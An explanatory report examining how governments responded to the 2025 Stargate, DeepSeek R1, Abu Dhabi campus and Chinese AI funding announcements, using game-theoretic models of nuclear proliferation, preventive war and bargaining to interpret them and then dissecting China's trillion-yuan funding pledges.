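# How governments reacted to the big AI investment announcements of 2025: Stargate, DeepSeek, and the Chinese and Gulf data center plans

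## What was announced in 2025, and why governments took notice

In 2025, companies and governments publicly displayed their growing capability in artificial intelligence (AI). In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched a leading American one on many tests. A day later President Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan by a group of companies to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. In May Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi, and China was building large data centers throughout the year. Governments elsewhere had to work out what these displays meant for them and whether to respond.

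### Compute, chips and export controls

An AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters until its outputs are good enough. Training takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, and so does running the finished model for millions of users. Compute comes from specialized chips, chiefly those of the American company Nvidia, and developers often link thousands of them to train one large model.

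The chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Builders usually measure a site's size by its electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run there. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

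Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a government license for it. In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of two powerful Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H800, for Chinese customers, according to the news report *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025). China makes AI chips too, but far fewer than it wants. An article on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million of its H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China's own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

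Governments care who has the chips because of the money involved and because AI could bring political and military power. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that America's biggest technology companies are spending some $670 billion on compute in 2026 alone, about 2 percent of the country's GDP. It argues that the countries hosting the data centers will shape who controls AI, and that authoritarian states in the lead would gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. The paper is meant to persuade democracies to build faster, so it may overstate the stakes. Its figures on where computing power is located are harder to dispute. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, while all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers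 together appeared to have less computing power than one site in Indiana.

Compute is also easier for governments to influence than training methods, which can be emailed across borders. Chips pass through customs, and data centers need land and power lines.

### The announcements in order

*Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, dates a new Chinese AI investment fund to 19 January, a few days before Stargate was announced. Observers saw the fund as a response to tighter American chip controls.

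On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how an experimental first version learned to do this without worked examples of good reasoning. The model generated 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program checked the final result against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The first version's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. Its outputs were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1.

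R1 scored 79.8 percent on that competition, against 79.2 for o1, the reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. R1 was slightly ahead on another mathematics test, slightly behind in competitive programming, and clearly behind on a test of factual recall, where it scored 30.1 percent against o1's 47.0. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult. DeepSeek's release note (2025) called R1 "on par" with o1, which was a fair description of its mathematics results but too generous about its general knowledge.

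R1 was also hard to ignore because it was open-weight and cheap to use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and R1's license also allowed commercial use and distillation (training another model on its outputs). According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while DeepSeek charged $2.19.

But the reported cost of making R1 startled people most. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, R1's base model, at about $5.6 million. Models of that class usually cost tens to hundreds of millions, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company. Skeptics noted that the figure left out salaries, data, failed training runs and other research. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure.

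DeepSeek did not publish a figure for R1 itself until September 2025, and it was even smaller, at $294,000. *DeepSeek-R1* bases this on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, all for work done on top of the finished V3. Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Both of DeepSeek's figures may well be accurate, but they cover particular training runs and give little indication of what it costs to build a company able to do them.

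Investors sold without waiting for such distinctions, and Nvidia lost $600 billion of market value on 27 January. Chatham House thought R1 was reviving doubts about whether chip controls worked at all. The $5.6 million figure encouraged those doubts, because withholding chips achieves little if a top model costs so little. The hardware supports a more cautious conclusion. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800s, American-designed chips that, according to Nvidia, DeepSeek received before restrictions took effect.

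Stargate was announced on 21 January, the day after R1's release, and at first drew more attention. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", including $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the American software company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

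The American government put up none of the initial $100 billion. Fortune (2025) described the money as private capital, although one investor, MGX, is a sovereign wealth fund. Trump offered only to help with emergency declarations. Yet the companies announced the project at the White House and called it a "strategic capability" for the national security of America and its allies, so foreign ministries did not have to infer that it had military significance.

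Trump's Gulf tour, which had taken him to Riyadh two days earlier, ended on 15 May with the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus, led by the Emirati AI company G42 and starting with one gigawatt. Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington listed OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network company Cisco as partners, and said he expected 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). The $200 billion often mentioned alongside the campus is the total for all the deals announced during Trump's visit to the UAE, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025).

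China's data centers are easier to follow by site than by announcement. One of the better documented is the technology company Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By August 2026 the site had grown to an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. It has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, which is in Tennessee. Bloomberg has reported plans for a larger site in Inner Mongolia, of roughly one gigawatt, for DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the plans.

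### Money promised, buildings under construction, a capability shown

These events gave other governments very different kinds of evidence.

Stargate's $500 billion was a pledge, and outside governments could see who had signed the statement but not whether the funds existed. OpenAI described the investment as an intention, while Trump, in remarks that Just Security recorded, spoke of a company that "will invest $500 billion at least". Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, publicly attacked the project's financing. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, one of Stargate's technology partners, would vouch only for his own company's $80 billion. Because people this close to the deal disagreed about the money, an analyst in Beijing or Brussels had little chance of determining whether it was available.

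Construction is better evidence than an announcement, because it costs money and can be seen from above. At the White House, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, said that ten Stargate data centers were already under construction, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Crusoe (2025), the company building the first site, in Abilene, Texas, dates the start of work to June 2024, seven months before the announcement. The site was intended for OpenAI before Stargate existed. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle had originally planned to lease it and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. The second phase, which Crusoe announced in March 2025, was to expand the campus from two buildings to eight and bring its power capacity to 1.2 gigawatts.

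Governments, like anyone else with access to commercial satellite images, can use them to check a builder's claims about its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a smaller Emirati project, a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. The builder, Khazna, declared the steel structures complete on 21 April 2025, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

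Analysts can count cooling units in satellite images to estimate a site's power use, but only roughly. For one site in Memphis, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The images also don't show which chips are inside, how many there are, or what they are used for. Coverage is incomplete too. When Epoch AI opened its public database in late 2025, the 13 large American sites in it held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China uses its compute unless sellers are required to identify their customers.

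R1 was the year's strongest evidence of what a rival could do, because any government with suitable hardware could download the model and test it the week it was released instead of relying on DeepSeek's claims. Outside scientists later reviewed the work for the journal *Nature*, which is rare for a company's model, and one of them told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". But R1 could not reveal how many chips DeepSeek owned, how much it had spent in total, or how good its next model would be.

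The kind of evidence also affects what a government can still do. A planned data center needs chips, power and several years to build, and another state may be able to withhold or sell some of what it needs. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once people have copied it, but a government that dislikes it can ban its use at home, build a competitor or try to hold back the next model.

Dates need care for the same reason. Chip controls on China date from 2022, Huawei's site from 2023 and the Texas site from 2024, so an act that came after an announcement was not necessarily a response to it. A minister can easily link a budget that was already before parliament to Stargate. The question for each government is therefore whether it tried to stop the rival program, match it or bargain over it, or carried on much as it would have anyway.

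## What models of weapons proliferation predict

Political scientists have studied the choice between stopping a rival's program, matching it and bargaining over it mainly in the case of nuclear weapons. Their models start by asking why states fight at all, since war destroys things both sides value and some peaceful division of whatever they are quarreling over should leave both better off. In 1995 James Fearon showed how a power shift, meaning a change in how well each side would do if a dispute came to force, can rule out such a deal. In what theorists call a commitment problem, a state that expects to be stronger next year cannot credibly promise not to demand more then, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

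Fearon's model, like many after it, treated the shift in power as something that happens to states, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments. Such shifts are endogenous, meaning that a state chooses them and a rival can try to deter them. A data center is more like one of these investments than like ordinary growth, because someone has to decide to build it and other governments can watch it go up.

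### Investing under the threat of attack

The model has two states and two periods. T, the target, may invest in a new military capability, and D, its rival, may attack before the capability is ready. In each period the two divide something worth 1 in total, which could stand for territory, influence or money. If they fought while T had only its present forces, T could expect w_T(0) and D could expect w_D(0). Once an investment has matured, T could expect a larger amount, w_T(1). The first period runs in this order:

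1. T decides whether to invest, at cost k.
2. D receives a signal. If T has invested, D detects it with probability p_s. If T has not invested, D detects nothing, so there are no false alarms.
3. D either attacks or offers T a share. T accepts any share at least as large as what it could expect from fighting.

An attack destroys the investment. If D does not attack, T enters the second period stronger, and D must offer it w_T(1) instead of w_T(0) to keep the peace. Both sides discount the second period by a factor δ between 0 and 1. The investment is therefore worth δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] to T, and D loses the same amount.

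In the paper's appendix, Debs and Monteiro derive three conditions from this:

- Investing does not pay if δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k.
- Attacking does not pay if δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0). The right-hand side is the cost of war, which is the whole stake minus what the two sides could expect to carry away from a fight.
- The risk of detection deters T if (1 − p_s)δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k. T keeps its gain only when D misses the investment, which happens with probability 1 − p_s.

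Detection matters only if T would gain from investing and D would gain from attacking. The threat of attack then deters T by making the investment pointless. If D detects the investment and attacks, T loses nothing from the war itself, because D would have offered it no more than w_T(0) in peacetime, but T has spent k and gained nothing in return.

Suppose δ = 0.9, w_T(0) = 0.3, w_T(1) = 0.6, k = 0.05 and w_D(0) = 0.5. The investment brings T 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, far more than its cost of 0.05. T and D would together lose 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 in a war, which is less than the 0.27 that D stands to lose if the investment matures. D would therefore rather attack first, expecting 1.13 over the two periods from attacking and 1.06 from standing by. T holds back only if (1 − p_s) × 0.27 ≤ 0.05, so D needs at least about a 0.81 chance of detecting the investment to deter it.

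When detection is less likely than that, neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If T never invested, D would trust a clean signal and T could profit by cheating. If T always invested, D would always attack and T would have wasted its money. In equilibrium both act unpredictably, with probabilities that follow from formulas in the appendix. For the numbers above they come out like this:

| Chance that D detects an investment | T invests | D attacks after detecting nothing | War breaks out | Share of wars against a T that had not invested |
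|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 77% | 80% | 21% |
| 50% | 85% | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 80% | 93% | 7% | 77% | under 1% |
| 85% | never | never | never | no wars |

Better intelligence barely lowers the risk of war until it crosses the threshold, and then the risk disappears. This sudden drop results from the model's simplicity, and the percentages are not forecasts. The last column is of more practical interest because it shows that a state with poor intelligence will sometimes attack a rival that was doing nothing. Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate their theory.

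Now suppose T already has nuclear weapons and D's payoff from war is −1. War then means a loss of 1 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.7. Even if the new capability let T take the entire stake in the second period, D would lose only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 by letting T develop it. D therefore never gains by attacking, and T can invest openly.

The result is a little weaker in the appendix's infinitely repeated version of the game, where an attack sets T back by a fixed number of periods, because D weighs one war against an advantage that may last a long time. If T always starts again as soon as it can, a war that lowers D's payoff by 1.7 becomes worthwhile once it delays T by nine periods or more. If war lowers D's payoff by at least 2.7, to −2 or below, no delay is long enough to justify it. A nuclear war would presumably be much worse than that. For targets without nuclear weapons, though, the length of the delay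 could determine whether an attack is worthwhile, and builders can put up the largest data centers in under two years if they can get the chips.

In the model, a rival may leave a state that invests openly alone because it expects only a small power shift, or because it expects a large one but regards war as far too damaging. The absence of an attack doesn't show which. China did not attack the Stargate site in Texas, but we can't infer from that how much Chinese leaders expected AI to change the balance of power, because attacking a nuclear-armed country would have been ruinous whatever they expected. A rival's spending on slowing or matching the program is better evidence of how large a shift it expects.

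The model fits data centers awkwardly in two ways. First, the chance of detecting a large building is close to 1, but the chance of detecting what its owner does with the chips is much lower, and that use is what mostly concerns a rival worried about military applications. Second, T pays the cost k in the model, whereas private companies paid for most of Stargate and hoped to earn the money back. As k approaches zero, the detection condition holds only if detection is certain. It is therefore almost impossible to deter a commercially profitable investment by threatening to destroy it, unless the investors think they will probably lose it before it has earned anything.

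### Waiting to attack, and the danger to third states

A rival may also hold off attacking because the weapon is unlikely to arrive soon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a state, A, that has a new weapon and another, B, that may acquire it in any period with some probability. A cannot influence that probability except by going to war. B cannot promise to leave the weapon unused in later bargaining, and it can compensate A only with a larger share of what they are bargaining over until the weapon arrives. A attacks if the shift in power from B's getting the weapon would be larger than the combined costs of war and is likely enough to come soon.

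Suppose A would win a war 80 percent of the time while it alone has the weapon, but only 50 percent of the time once both have it. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in every later period, and the discount factor is again 0.9. By Bas and Coe's formula, A attacks only if B has more than a one-in-three chance of getting the weapon in each period. If war lowered each side's payoff by 0.15 instead, A would not attack even if B were certain to get the weapon.

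B's chances of success usually improve as it works. A therefore has reason to put off war until B seems close, though B may succeed sooner than A expects. Bas and Coe interpret President Harry Truman's inaction before the first Soviet nuclear test this way. American officials knew about the Soviet program but expected it to take much longer than it did. Some historians put more weight on American military unreadiness or moral qualms, and Bas and Coe mean their interpretation to supplement those accounts. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), they later modeled a state that chooses whether to run a program at all, and again found that its rival watches and waits until success seems imminent.

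This means the absence of attacks in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence about later years. It also gives a state with an unfinished program good reason to hide its progress, because a rival that can't tell how close it is has less cause to strike at any given moment. The companies and governments of 2025 instead publicized their plans, perhaps because they wanted investors and customers more than they feared an attack, but more likely because they hardly considered the possibility of one.

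Bas and Coe also find that a new weapon can lead to war between bystanders to the rivalry that produced it. War can break out before either side has the weapon, if one is much more likely to get it first. They apply this to Egypt and Israel in 1967, when neither had a deliverable nuclear weapon but Israel was far ahead, which gave Egypt a reason to act early. They acknowledge that historians dispute how much the Israeli program contributed to the Six-Day War. Their older example is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where Māori tribes that had just obtained European firearms attacked tribes that had none. In both regions, outsiders had developed the weapons for their own rivalries.

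A great power that supplies arms can cause a war it does not want. Bas and Coe advise such a power to change its deliveries slowly, conceal signs of coming changes, and match what the other side's patron provides. If advanced chips affect regional power as arms do, announcing a huge AI campus for one Gulf state during a presidential visit goes against their advice to conceal changes. It is uncertain whether chips affect regional power that much, and watching how neighboring states respond is one way to find out.

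All these models may exaggerate the danger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that earlier models predict too much war because they leave out how states keep revising their uncertain estimates of each other's power. Its tests on past power shifts and wars support this correction, though commitment problems can still cause war in its model. In 2025, governments were unsure what a given amount of compute would bring, which by this account would have made an attack less likely.

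### Slowing a rival without going to war

In Debs and Monteiro's model, D can only attack or stand by. Real governments have many choices in between, such as the sanctions, tariffs, cyberattacks, drone strikes and support for the rival's enemies that Kenkel and Schram (2023) list. Measures that slow the rival's growth are the most relevant here.

Schram (2021) finds that "hassling", low-level conflict that weakens a rising state, can prevent a larger war, because a declining state that has slowed its rival has less reason to start one. Officials and scholars often worry that such operations will escalate. His cases are Israel's Operation Outside the Box in 2007, which destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, the American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014. But hassling may only postpone a war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine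 in 2022, after the article appeared.

The earlier example shows why hassling can be attractive. Suppose D can halve T's gain, so that w_T(1) is 0.45 instead of 0.6. D's loss in the second period falls from 0.27 to 0.135, which is less than the 0.2 it would lose by going to war, so D no longer benefits from attacking. With hassling, D expects 1.195 over the two periods, minus any losses from the hassling itself, compared with 1.13 from war and 1.06 from doing nothing. Hassling is D's best choice as long as those losses are less than 0.065.

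If T has nuclear weapons and war is out of the question, D only has to compare hassling with doing nothing, and it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.135 to hassle T. Nuclear weapons rule out a preventive attack but don't remove the motive to slow a rival. We should therefore expect prevention between nuclear powers to take the form of denial, meaning the withholding of inputs such as chips, tools or know-how. Export controls, like hassling, act on the size of the coming shift in power, though they are not low-level warfare in Schram's sense.

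Getting better at hassling a rising state can lead to a worse outcome, because the rising state adjusts its behavior. Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* shows this in a model where the rising state does not know how well its rival can hassle it, and so cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Chip controls raise a similar problem, since the restricted country can stockpile chips, smuggle them or build its own industry. A government that judges controls only by the chips they withhold this year will miss those reactions.

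Mild containment does not always mean hostility, because even states with compatible goals may restrict each other for a while. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state facing a rising rival. In the model, the rival's friendly gestures are easier to believe if the declining state contains it a little, short of war. A rising state with hostile aims gains less by pretending to cooperate if the containment will continue regardless, so one that does cooperate is more likely to be sincere.

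When states trade, the rising one may instead restrain itself. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising and a declining power that bargain over the gains from a shared market. The declining power can start a war, which can also represent a trade war fought with tariffs or embargoes, and the winner takes the whole market. The rising power can remove barriers that limit the market's size, but doing so at once would give the declining power more to win while it is still the likelier winner. Keeping the barriers for a time makes war less attractive, because there is less to win and the declining power would give up the larger market that peace would eventually bring.

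Market barriers can make a trade war much less attractive to a declining power. Suppose that an open market would be worth 1 in each period, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9, and that the declining power's chance of winning a trade war is about to fall from 70 to 60 percent. If the rising power opens the market immediately, the war must cost the declining power at least 6 to be unattractive. If barriers halve the market's value, even a war that costs very little is unattractive. The barriers don't change the size of the power shift, which is the main difference from hassling.

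Liu and Wen use this model to explain why the United States and China traded fairly peacefully until 2018. Trade barriers remained high until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, then fell, and trade and Chinese economic power grew faster than American officials had expected. This order of events fits the model, but the trade war began 17 years after China joined, under a president with long-standing views on tariffs. Liu and Wen's account also relies on the end of the Cold War and disappointed hopes that China would become democratic. The model is most useful as a warning that closer trade can give a declining power more reason to start an economic fight, and that a rising power may have strategic reasons for keeping its market partly closed.

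### Why states copy each other's programs

A government can also start its own program instead of trying to stop a rival's. The usual explanation is security. Once a state has nuclear weapons, its enemies need them too, and then so do the enemies of those enemies. After Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin demanded an atomic bomb in the shortest possible time. States that cannot afford their own weapons can rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, but they must trust the ally to take risks for them.

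In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) accepts that security explains some cases but adds two other motives. One is domestic politics, where scientists, officers or politicians want a program for their own purposes and then look for a threat to justify it. The other is what he calls norms and others would call prestige, since a weapon can symbolize a modern, important state.

India is Sagan's main evidence for the domestic politics explanation. He finds that India neither began a crash program nor searched hard for a nuclear protector after China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. The security explanation predicts one or the other. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, partly because of estimated costs of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and said that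 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the separation plants. Shastri partly gave way and approved preparatory work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, but Bhabha's successor stopped the work.

India finally tested a device in May 1974, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi faced a recession, riots and a railroad strike. The defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the following month. Sagan admits that nobody knows for certain why she approved the test, but the decision bypassed the defense ministry, so it does not seem to have come from a careful strategic review.

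Farago (2025) disagrees in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. Drawing on work by the political scientist Sumit Ganguly, he points out that Shastri asked the superpowers for guarantees after the Chinese test and told Bhabha to shorten the time needed to make an explosive. China then threatened India during its 1965 war with Pakistan, and the United States pressured India during the war of 1971. Farago concludes that security concerns determined the outcome, though the domestic struggle delayed it. He makes a similar argument about Iran. Its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, thought nuclear weapons were un-Islamic and cut back the country's nuclear program, but the war with Iraq led the regime to revive it.

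Sagan's account better explains the timing of India's test and the secrecy around it, while Farago's better explains why successive governments kept the option open. Neither account is supported by a document in which Gandhi gives her reasons.

These motives are as hard to separate in AI as in weapons programs. A government that pays for a national model or a domestic data center may fear dependence on foreigners, want jobs in a particular region, or dislike being left off a list of leading countries. All of these count as imitation if the government acted because another state had a program. But a program that began out of fear might shrink if an ally offered dependable access to compute, while one that ministers value for its prestige or jobs would probably continue.

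Sagan also criticizes the evidence historians usually use to establish the security motive. They rely on statements by leaders, who have an interest in claiming they acted for the nation's safety, and on the appearance of a threat shortly before the decision. Both kinds of evidence are plentiful for AI.

### Bargaining with an unfinished program

An unfinished program can be valuable to a state because other states may offer concessions to have it stopped. A Carnegie Endowment (2018) article describes how this bargaining can begin under pressure. When Iran's covert nuclear work came to light, its negotiators decided in 2003 to seek the largest concessions they could get in return for cooperating, according to a former spokesman for their team. Countries often discover the bargaining value of a nuclear project after others object, and the article does not suggest that they start such expensive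 projects merely to have something to trade.

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state is best able to extract concessions from Washington when its nuclear program is advanced enough to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but not so advanced that nobody believes its promise to refrain. A concession that does not lead to restraint is wasted. In a later book with case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, Volpe places the most useful point at about the capacity to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a weapon.

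AI has no such recognized threshold. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but the compute that matters today may be commonplace in two years, and a promise not to train a certain kind of model would be hard to check. Restraint is therefore harder to trade for concessions than access to chips and data centers, which the seller can deliver in stages and cut off if the buyer breaks the terms. By Volpe's reasoning, governments bargaining over AI would mostly negotiate who gets chips and on what conditions, and would rarely offer to halt a program.

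Bas and Coe find that states can reach a nonproliferation deal only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely when a weapons program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat behind it is also stronger, because breaking it would bring immediate conflict and not just sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep building.

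Offering a state concessions not to invest has another weakness in the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's game, because D has to keep making them for as long as T could still invest. Larger concessions give D more reason to attack, since a successful attack would remove the danger without them. A patient T also demands more, because it places a higher value on the future gains from investing. Under some conditions, no concession is both large enough to satisfy T and small enough for D to prefer it to war. Where an attack is out of the question, as it is between nuclear powers, D isn't tempted to attack, but it also has less of a threat with which to limit T's demands.

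### Four tests for the responses

The following questions are a way of applying these ideas to what governments did after the announcements of 2025.

**Did the act follow the announcement, and did the government cite it?** Acts that came before the announcement, such as the 2022 chip controls, can't be reactions to it. Citing Stargate or DeepSeek is not enough to show that a government was reacting, for the reason Sagan gives. A budget that grew or a plan that changed direction after the announcement is better evidence. If a government would have done the same thing without the announcement, its act does not count as prevention, imitation or bargaining.

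Withholding chips from a rival is preventive because it limits the rival's capability, while building a national data center is imitative because it adds to the government's own. Some policies do both, so classifying them requires judging how much each purpose counted. The political scientist Jack Levy raises the same difficulty about preventive war, since most wars have several causes and it is unclear how important the fear of a rising rival must be before a war counts as preventive. He prefers to treat prevention as a strategy that a state pursues, not as a type of war. Likewise, a government can follow a preventive strategy in one policy while imitating the rival in another.

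The cost of a government's reaction helps show how much it expects AI to matter, which open investment without an attack leaves unclear. In the worked example, D would accept a loss of up to 0.135 to halve T's gain, and less if the expected shift were smaller. A government that gives up large export sales, or diverts billions from other uses, probably expects AI to matter a good deal. A speech or a strategy document costs almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of what a government believes. The cost is informative only if the government or its country bears it, so money that private investors would have spent anyway is weak evidence of the state's fears.

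A chip ban is denial if it stays in place whatever the rival offers. If the government would lift it in exchange for minerals, money or a change of policy, it is bargaining, even if officials describe it as a matter of national security. The text of an export rule rarely shows which one it is. How the government responds to an offer is much better evidence, and a government can switch between denial and bargaining without changing the rule.

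## China's response to Stargate

Within a week of the White House event, technology websites reported that China had answered Stargate with its own plan. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) put the plan at one trillion yuan, about $138 billion, and described it as an entirely state-sponsored effort to expand data centers and supply AI chips. The site's only source was a post on X. Wccftech, another hardware site, also wrote that China had pledged a trillion yuan, but the announcement it quoted named only the Bank of China, a state-controlled commercial bank that is separate from the central bank, the People's Bank of China. Most of what the Bank of China offered was credit.

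Other articles used the word "response" more loosely. In *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project*, López wrote that China's response was already under way, citing at least 250 advanced data centers that China had finished or nearly finished by June 2024, seven months before Trump announced Stargate.

### Where the trillion yuan came from

Three Chinese sources of money became public in early 2025, and press accounts tended to blur them together.

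The first was a national AI investment fund. Chinese company records date its approval to 17 January, four days before Stargate was announced, according to Qi in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Chatham House dates the fund to 19 January, also before Stargate. The fund's owners have committed to pay in 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), its registered capital. One owner is the third phase of the Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund. The government set up that phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The other owner is a state-backed investment manager in Shanghai.

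The AI fund buys shares in companies. According to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, Zhang Jianhua, an official at the industry ministry, said in April 2025 that the fund would invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and he singled out AI for robots. Data centers are therefore only part of what it invests in.

The Bank of China's pledge was the only one of the three to follow Stargate within days. The bank promised at least one trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI industry. ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* lists support for computing centers and for AI in fields such as biomanufacturing, along with property insurance and help raising money on capital markets. In the bank's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report*, the chairman counts the plan among the bank's 2024 achievements. This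 suggests that the work began well before Stargate, although a report compiled in 2025 might also have included recent news.

The bank's progress figures make the trillion-yuan pledge look less dramatic. By the end of June, about five months after the pledge, the bank had a credit balance of more than 400 billion yuan with over 2,300 AI companies, according to the Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*. It had also provided some 82 billion yuan in other services, such as equity, insurance and leasing. The credit balance probably includes credit extended before the pledge, since a trillion yuan over five years would take two years to reach 400 billion at an even pace. That amount equals less than a tenth of the bank's 4.59 trillion yuan in technology loans.

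Chinese state banks have also made pledges of this size in other fields, with no apparent link to an American announcement. In May 2026 the Bank of China pledged at least one trillion yuan for biomedicine, again over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). Another state bank, ICBC, has promised private companies at least six trillion yuan over three years, China Daily reported.

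The third source, a state venture capital guidance fund announced in March 2025, happens to have the same headline figure. Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's economic planning agency, said the fund would bring in about a trillion yuan over 20 years from local governments and private firms. The state puts some money into a guidance fund and hopes to attract much more from others, so the trillion is a target for the total. Nover, in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, linked the fund to the confidence that followed DeepSeek's success, not to Stargate. According to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026), the government had launched the fund by February 2026, still with an "estimated total scale" of one trillion yuan, and an official said it would concentrate on young companies in "hard tech". AI is one of several fields it can invest in.

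| | Made public | Headline sum | Kind of money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | January 2025, before Stargate | $8.2 billion | State-backed purchases of company shares | Not stated |
| Bank of China plan | January 2025, days after Stargate | At least $138 billion | Mostly bank credit | 5 years |
| Venture capital guidance fund | March 2025 | About $138 billion | State money plus what it attracts | 20 years |
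| Stargate | 21 January 2025 | $500 billion | Private investment | 4 years |

Divided by its period, Stargate comes to $125 billion a year, the bank's plan to about $28 billion and the guidance fund to about $7 billion, but these are still different kinds of money. A bank gets its loans back and can lend the same money again, while a company that has bought chips with its investment has spent it. Stargate's $500 billion was also for AI infrastructure in one country, mainly for one company, while the Chinese money could go to a robotics start-up or an insurance policy. We also can't add the Chinese sums together to get a national total. The AI fund draws on the Big Fund's capital, so counting both would count some of the money twice, and a company could take money from the AI fund and a loan from the Bank of China to build the same data center.

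### What Chinese officials said about Stargate

Chinese leaders seem to have said very little about Stargate. The closest to a response came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who was at the World Economic Forum in Davos on the day of the announcement. Asked how AI could serve humanity, he said China would not "blindly follow others' practices" or engage in excessive international competition, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver needs working brakes before stepping on the gas.

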